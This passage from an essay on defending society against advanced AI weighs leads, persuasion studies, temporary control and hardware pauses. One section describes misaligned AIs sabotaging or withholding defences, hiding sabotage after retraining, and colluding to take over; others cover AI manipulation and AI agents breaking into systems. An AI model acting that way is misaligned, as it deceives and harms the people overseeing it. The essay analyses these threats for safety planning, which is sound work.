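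They disagree mainly about how fast progress will be, whether anyone will have a trustworthy AI, and how many developers will remain independent of the leader.

### How much a six-month lead matters

Kokotajlo feared that defenders with aligned AI would lose if they were six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might transform the economy, replied that six months seemed fine because taking over and rolling out physical defences would both take years. If an AI needed three years to build its robot army, defenders who started six months later would still have two and a half years to prepare.

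Both could be right, because the value of a lead depends on how fast capabilities grow. If a capability doubles every *d* months, a developer *L* months ahead has 2 to the power *L*/*d* times its rival's capability.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
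| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

Factories and power stations have historically grown at rates nearer the top of the table. If robots could build more robots, growth might be much faster. An AI that improved its own software might also reach the lower rows before anyone had built many factories. Davidson's reply is therefore convincing for an attack that needs a lot of construction, but less convincing for one that needs a new idea, such as a pathogen that gets past existing defences. Kokotajlo worried that the stronger AI would think of something the weaker one had missed, or sabotage the weaker one's preparations.

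An AI developer can already lead many of its rivals by months. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many rivals to match its restricted Mythos model within six to twelve months. Such a lead matters less while people still have to carry out most of what an AI proposes. Kokotajlo agreed that slower progress would leave more time to develop and install defences, and Buterin said that his case becomes stronger the longer advanced AI takes to arrive.

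### When the attacker designs the defences

In the discussion of Buterin's essay, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski raised a more basic problem, which is that any advanced defence in *AI 2027* would come from the most capable AIs, and these all belong to one coalition. If a defence threatened their plans, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. This answers Buterin's argument about secure code, since the 100 million copies might be able to write it but choose not to.

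Davidson doubted that an AI could hold back good defences unnoticed. He imagined OpenBrain's employees asking the AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be evidence of sabotage, and the company could retrain the AI. He admitted that OpenBrain would probably not make this much effort, and that it was unclear how much the comparison would help.

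The evidence might also be weak, because an honest AI can miss good ideas too. Suppose the employees initially think there is a 10% chance that their AI is misaligned. Suppose also that a misaligned AI would leave out at least one of the experts' best ideas 90% of the time, and an honest one 50% of the time. Finding a missing idea would then raise their estimate to only about 17%. Few companies would shut down their most valuable product over a 17% chance of misalignment. Retraining the AI could also backfire by teaching it to hide sabotage better.

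Kokotajlo compared the employees' position with the public's towards OpenAI today. He thought it quite plausible that OpenAI is doing none of the ten things outside experts would most recommend to avoid concentrating power, yet there is no consensus that this proves bad intentions. A misaligned AI could similarly run impressive defence projects and neglect only those that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher in the discussion, thought the comparison understated the employees' power, which would be more like that of the US government and civil society acting together than that of a few campaign groups. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences, but in his scenario its leaders trust the AI and worry about China.

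Sabotage also matters less when people can test the defence. Anybody with a particle counter can check an air filter, and a small program can check a formal proof about software, no matter who produced them. Such tests are less useful against a hidden weakness. A commenter, Viliam, suggested that an AI could invent a deadly virus and then supply filters that stop every virus except that one. A filter that traps particles by size would be hard to rig this way, but a vaccine or a device that adjusts the immune system has more places to hide a flaw. Where people fear sabotage, a simple defence they understand may be safer than a more effective one that only the AI understands.

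### Whether more developers would help

Buterin concluded that societies should avoid depending on a single AI, because nobody could resist a dominant system that turned out to be misaligned. He favours local security forces that use a mix of locally developed and open-source technology, and opposes joining a leading company just to help it win faster. Kokotajlo also rejected the assumption that one dominant, aligned AI is the only way forward. He would prefer to govern AGI through international coordination, which he thinks could work even if attack is generally easier than defence.

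Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one has a trustworthy system, but only if their failures are independent. If each of five developers has an independent 30% chance of building an aligned AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. If they all use the same method, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 30%. Demski expected even hundreds of companies to train their systems with similar methods and data. Variety in how developers train and test AI may therefore matter more than the number of developers.

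Several misaligned systems could also cooperate. Finnveden expected them to overthrow humanity and share the gains if none of them was aligned. Davidson asked why one of them would not side with people and expose the others. Another commenter, GideonF, gave the example of an AI that expects a third of the world's future resources from a joint takeover but might prefer an offer of 80% from humanity. If the takeover were certain to succeed, an AI that cared only about its expected share would do better to accept the offer as long as its chance of collecting the 80% was above about 42%, assuming it got nothing otherwise.

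People could make such promises more credible through courts and contracts, which an AI planning a coup could not use to reassure its partners. However, Thane Ruthenis argued that humanity could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would turn on its human partners once it no longer needed them. Finnveden supported offering deals but thought people would probably offer too little, even if offering enough would prevent a takeover. Such deals may be worth preparing, but a defence that relies on dishonest AIs betraying one another is a poor substitute for an AI that people can trust.

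Dividing power within a country raises a similar difficulty. Finnveden doubted that local police forces with their own AIs could resist a national military run by another AI. He thought governments might instead buy AI for different military units from different companies. Kokotajlo expected the United States to reject such arrangements because they would slow it down in a race with China.

### Why persuasion is harder to defend against

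An AI that could persuade people not to defend themselves would not need to defeat their filters or break their software. Buterin proposes more varied news sources and social networks, and personal AI that runs on its owner's device and serves the owner's interests. A person facing a super-persuader would then have an analyser only slightly weaker than the persuader. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker already scans messages on the user's phone for suspicious links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. If time is short, Buterin thinks it might be enough to give a personal analyser to the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions. Kokotajlo replied that no company in his scenario has a trustworthy analyser to offer them. China's AI in the scenario is also misaligned, and American leaders would not trust it anyway.

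The independent researcher Wei Dai gives a reason why such analysers might lag behind even if their makers are honest. A developer who wants an AI to manipulate people can easily measure whether their views or behaviour changed as intended, and can train the AI until it improves. Training an AI to protect people is harder because somebody has to distinguish manipulation from useful information. An assistant trained only to reduce persuasion could score perfectly by making its user ignore everybody, including a doctor with good advice.

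The asymmetry is smaller for narrow tasks. Developers can train software to recognise fraud because there is a definite answer to whether a link leads to a fake bank site, but there is often no definite answer to whether an emotional but accurate speech about immigration is manipulative.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United Kingdom to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and then rate their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to use, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters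 did.

AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers held AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a partner had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

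AI also changed what people did. In a further experiment, it persuaded people to give Save the Children an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for several years increased the average donation by about 7 pence.

These effects are large but far from mind control. The participants were paid to take part, and the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers could not detect any effect on a new donation decision. The results show that AI has passed expert humans at one form of persuasion, but not that it could persuade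 a government to ignore an obvious attack.

### Which information defences work

A simple warning can make people harder for AI to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) combined two experiments with 3,208 people and found that warnings cut AI's persuasive effect by about 48%. A general warning worked about as well as a specific one. If a warning cut the 12.9-point AI effect in the other study by the same proportion, it would fall to 6.7 points, somewhat below the debaters' effect without a warning. But a warning that made people discount whatever an AI told them would also make them less likely to be persuaded by true arguments.

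*AI Watchdog* (2026) is closer to Buterin's idea of a personal defender. It tested an assistant that gave people feedback while they talked to a manipulative AI. The immediate feedback made them less likely to follow the manipulative advice. Adding *cognitive forcing*, which makes people stop and think before they decide, gave no detectable benefit. People helped by the feedback did not report manipulation more often or become more aware of it afterwards. This is encouraging for anyone who wants protection without constant effort. But people who can't tell when an AI is manipulating them may also fail to notice if the assistant starts doing it, so they would need some other reason to trust its maker.

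Community Notes, the correction system on the social network X, relies on a crowd instead of a personal assistant. A note needs approval from people who usually disagree, so one political side or a group of similar fake accounts can't easily control the result. In 2025 Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by almost half after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the whole life of a post, because much of the sharing had already happened. The raters are widely distributed, but the company that owns X runs the system and could change or close it.

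Community Notes also can't correct claims that only one person sees. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI persuaded people in private conversations, where each person could hear different false claims. A personal assistant could check those claims, but only as well as its information and training allowed. Platforms could slow down chatbots or limit the length of their messages, since AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it was held to human speed. That would work only on platforms that enforced the limits, and an AI could still be as persuasive as an expert.

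Because the effect declines over several months, an official could also wait before making an irreversible decision and discuss it in the meantime with people who had not spoken to the same AI. But nobody has shown how much of the effect disappears within days, which is often all the time an official has. An AI that advises the same official every day could also renew its influence before it faded.

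## Using temporary control to buy time

Many defences would work if people had time to install them. A water company can replace its old pump controllers, and a government can buy respirators for every nurse, but neither can do so within a week of a dangerous AI model appearing on the internet. Some people therefore favour restricting a dangerous capability even though they don't expect the restriction to last.

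This position accepts that control will eventually fail, as Buterin argues, and that some capabilities would be disastrous if they spread today, as Bostrom fears. Control has to last only until defences are ready, so it can be far milder than a permanent ban. For example, a company could keep a model on its own servers for a year without home inspections or freedom tags.

### Why a few developers get there first

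Temporary control is possible because a dangerous capability usually starts in few hands. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express the performance *p* that a developer gets from spending *i* dollars on computing as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ converts dollars into computation, and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. Both improve over time as chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient. A given level of performance then costs less, so more developers can reach it. But a given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders keep advancing and tend to reach each new capability first.

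Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. If the cost of a dangerous capability fell as fast, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could reach that capability about 20 months after the leader, and one with a hundredth about 40 months after. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this delay to learn from leading developers which capabilities to expect, and want those developers to build defences with their stronger models. They warn that a stronger model may not help defenders in fields that greatly favour attackers, perhaps including biotechnology. A leader can also end the delay at once by publishing its model's parameters.

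### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguishes between controlling the most advanced systems and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The most advanced systems keep getting more expensive to train, so authorities have only a few developers to watch, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world where nuclear bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

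Toner concludes that trying to keep a fixed capability from terrorists indefinitely, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would be invasive and ineffective. She would lengthen the buffer instead. Developers can postpone its end by delaying open releases, and researchers can start it earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities. In 2025 she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving such help.

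People who call for nonproliferation often tell her, when pressed, that they want to delay open releases by only a year or two. Part of the dispute between control and defence is therefore about wording. She doesn't offer buffers as an answer to AI that takes power for itself, and she is pessimistic about how the world would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a society could use the time that temporary control provides. It sorts measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. Against a cyberattack on a power grid, governments could agree to prosecute the attackers (avoidance), engineers could repair software flaws (defence), and hospitals could install backup power (remedy). Avoidance can also mean keeping materials from attackers, so it overlaps with control.

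Society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. They recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model step by step. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they don't expect control of AI development to remain practical. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

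### Buterin's hardware pause

Buterin has proposed a temporary form of central control in case legal liability turns out to be too weak. He wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years if nearly superintelligent AI starts doing things that risk catastrophe.

Manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies could not stop one company's machines while exempting an army's. Consumer devices would need no signatures, and Buterin thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

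The pause would take time to put in place, because data centres would go on using older chips without the lock. It could also start by accident. If each body failed to sign one week in a thousand, because of a lost key or a quarrel, the chance of an unplanned shutdown would be about 14% a year.

Buterin calls liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because something that takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. Five years now looks too long. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a catalogue of research on how AI spreads, models that fit on consumer graphics chips match the performance of the most advanced AI within a year or less. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined over 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. At that pace, a 90% cut in computing power would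 delay the use of a given capability by only about a year. The real delay may be longer, because small models that score well on public tests are not always useful.

Governments could not easily solve this by restricting smaller computers. Puri estimated that disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns need less computing than ordinary uses such as predicting protein structures, so a limit low enough to prevent the campaigns would also block those uses.

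The pause suits a different danger from the one Toner has in mind. It might slow an AI that needs whole data centres, but it would also switch off the advanced models that defenders use to find software flaws. A criminal could still run an open model on a gaming computer.

### When a buffer is long enough

Temporary control succeeds if

buffer > time to find the defence + time to build it + time to install it − work done beforehand

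Suppose a water company needs one month to find the flaws in its pump controllers, three months to repair and test the software, and twelve months to install it, because each pump stops for maintenance only once a year. If the buffer is seven months, earlier work must cut nine months from the sixteen-month total. Before anyone finds the flaws, the company can list its controllers, disconnect those that don't need the internet and arrange more frequent maintenance.

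A buffer that is too short to protect every pump can still help. If the company updates its pumps at a steady rate, a seven-month buffer gives it time to protect a quarter of them, and a ten-month buffer gives it time to protect half. Protecting half helps less with pumps than with air filters, because an attacker can pick an unprotected pump.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a slow response does not by itself prove that safeguards are inadequate. Existing restrictions may already cover a new capability, or a developer may hold it back until the defences are ready. But delays can accumulate. If a new dangerous capability appeared every four months and defences against each took sixteen months to build, defenders would have to run four programmes at once.

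### How long buffers have been

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough measure of the buffer. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI measured how far back it had to go to find a date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the one it was catching up with. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for 2023 to October 2025.

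The gap on hacking is similar. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, it performed like closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In tests of models from 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

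CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on hacking, and one from December 2025 overall. The newest estimate, which Epoch AI published on 16 October 2026, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking. The two organisations use different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened since July.

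These averages may not apply to a sudden advance. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says its results do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. It also warns against applying the figures to other fields, so there is no comparable measurement for biology.

### What the gap leaves out

Someone who steals a model doesn't have to wait for an open one. If a developer had a 5% chance each month of losing its best model to thieves, the chance over six months would be 26%. A spy agency would have no reason to publish what it stole, so the theft would not show up in the gap between public models. Models can also leak quickly. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request.

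Attackers may also get past the safeguards on a closed model and use it directly. Rivals can train their own models on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of two American models. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If distillation is common, withholding a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, should buy more time than selling access while keeping the parameters secret.

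Other omissions suggest that the buffer is longer than it looks. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which their developers can prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, which Epoch AI cannot score. A single test can be especially misleading. GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known software flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

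*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) also points out that an attacker needs more than what test scores measure. Growing a virus takes practical skill, which AI did not clearly give the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Having to learn that skill may add years to the buffer for a novice, but little for a trained virologist.

### Which defences fit

The table compares several defences with a buffer of four to seven months. The times for browsers and vaccines come from experience. The other times are rough judgements because they depend heavily on how much people prepare and spend.

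| Defence | Time to wide protection | Ready within four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically updated browser | Weeks after somebody finds the flaw | Yes |
| Industrial equipment | Often years | Only if owners did most of the work beforehand |
| New vaccine | For Covid, 326 days to authorise and another year to reach half the world | No |
| Stockpiled masks | Days to weeks | Yes, if somebody has already bought them |
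| Air cleaning in buildings | Years for a whole country | Only for the most important rooms |

Firefox is an example of what defenders can do with the time that temporary control buys. Anthropic reports that a single release gave hundreds of millions of users fixes for the first flaws that Claude found in the browser. After gaining access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

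But each patch starts a second, much shorter race, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late. This protects them less when AI can work from the patch alone. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working attacks from eight of them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done the same with patches that were already public but had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 per attack. If an attacker has an open model, Mozilla may have only days to deliver a patch after publishing it.

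In other cases, such as power stations that can't shut down for repairs, installing a defence usually takes longer than inventing it. Equipping American commercial buildings with home-made air cleaners would take nearly 300 million of them, or about 1.4 million a day for seven months. Starting with the most crowded 5% of floor space would take about 70,000 a day, which is much more plausible.

For vaccines against unknown pathogens, the time before an attack is mainly useful for building factories and planning trials. Even a tool that speeds up vaccine design has to reach the people who would use it. Moulange (2025), in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, complains that researchers often publish such tools without checking whether vaccine developers want them or can make them work. He proposes giving developers early versions to practise with and testing in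 trials how much the tools help them.

### Would temporary control end?

Buterin's fear of a protector who never gives up power has some basis, because temporary powers sometimes last. In the Patriot Act of 2001, the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until 2020, when it let them lapse. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards for the Second World War and kept them until 1952. Expiry dates can therefore fail, and emergency powers can end, but two examples are too few to show how often either happens.

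Setting up a system of control may also take a great deal of effort, even if people use it only briefly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Officials who have built such a system for one AI capability will be tempted to keep it for the next.

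Buterin's pause has some protection against this, because it would also shut down the machines of any government that wanted to prolong it. But restarting the hardware would take all three signatures, so any one body could extend the pause indefinitely. A safer rule would end the pause on a fixed date unless all three bodies voted to continue it, though one body could then end it too early.

Z.ai has tried restricting a model for a fixed period. In August 2026, Axios reports, it withheld GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks and gave selected security partners access while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models and treat the restriction as permanent. A two-week restriction is hard to abuse, but it barely gives defenders enough time to update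 a browser. A longer restriction could end when defenders reach a stated goal, such as updating 90% of the affected devices, or after a year, whichever comes first.

### Would defenders use the time?

If control doubles the time defenders have from six months to twelve, but they then work at half the speed, they finish no more than before. Buterin considers a year of wartime effort easily worth a hundred years of complacent work, so his pause depends on people treating it as an emergency. Control may weaken that urgency by making attacks rarer.

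Toner wants several large, urgent projects during each buffer, and says that readers who feel relaxed after reading her argument have misunderstood her. Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws suggests that time can be wasted through a shortage of maintainers as well as a lack of urgency.

### Defenders outside the circle

Restricting a model can also delay the people it is supposed to protect. If criminals and a small hospital both have to wait six months for an open model, the hospital gets no head start in using it. The hospital may still receive software fixes made by organisations with early access, unless it depends on unusual software. A spy agency that stole the model on the first day would be six months ahead of the hospital.

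Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. That is a good reason to give hospitals a head start, but restricting access gives them one only if they are among those with access.

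*Who Does Withholding Delay?* asks anyone who claims that restriction buys time to say whom it delays, what else those people could use, and which protections will be ready by when. It also asks how often a developer's safeguards block legitimate defensive work and how long a defender has to wait for an exception, since an approval that takes two days may be useless during a break-in.

Biology has the same problem. In October 2025 Moulange wrote that many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company, although OpenAI had warned in June that its upcoming models might help novices build biological weapons. OpenAI has since offered its Rosalind model to vetted biodefence developers. Such selected access fits temporary control well if small public laboratories can get it as easily as large companies, and if they get it before the open models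 are released.
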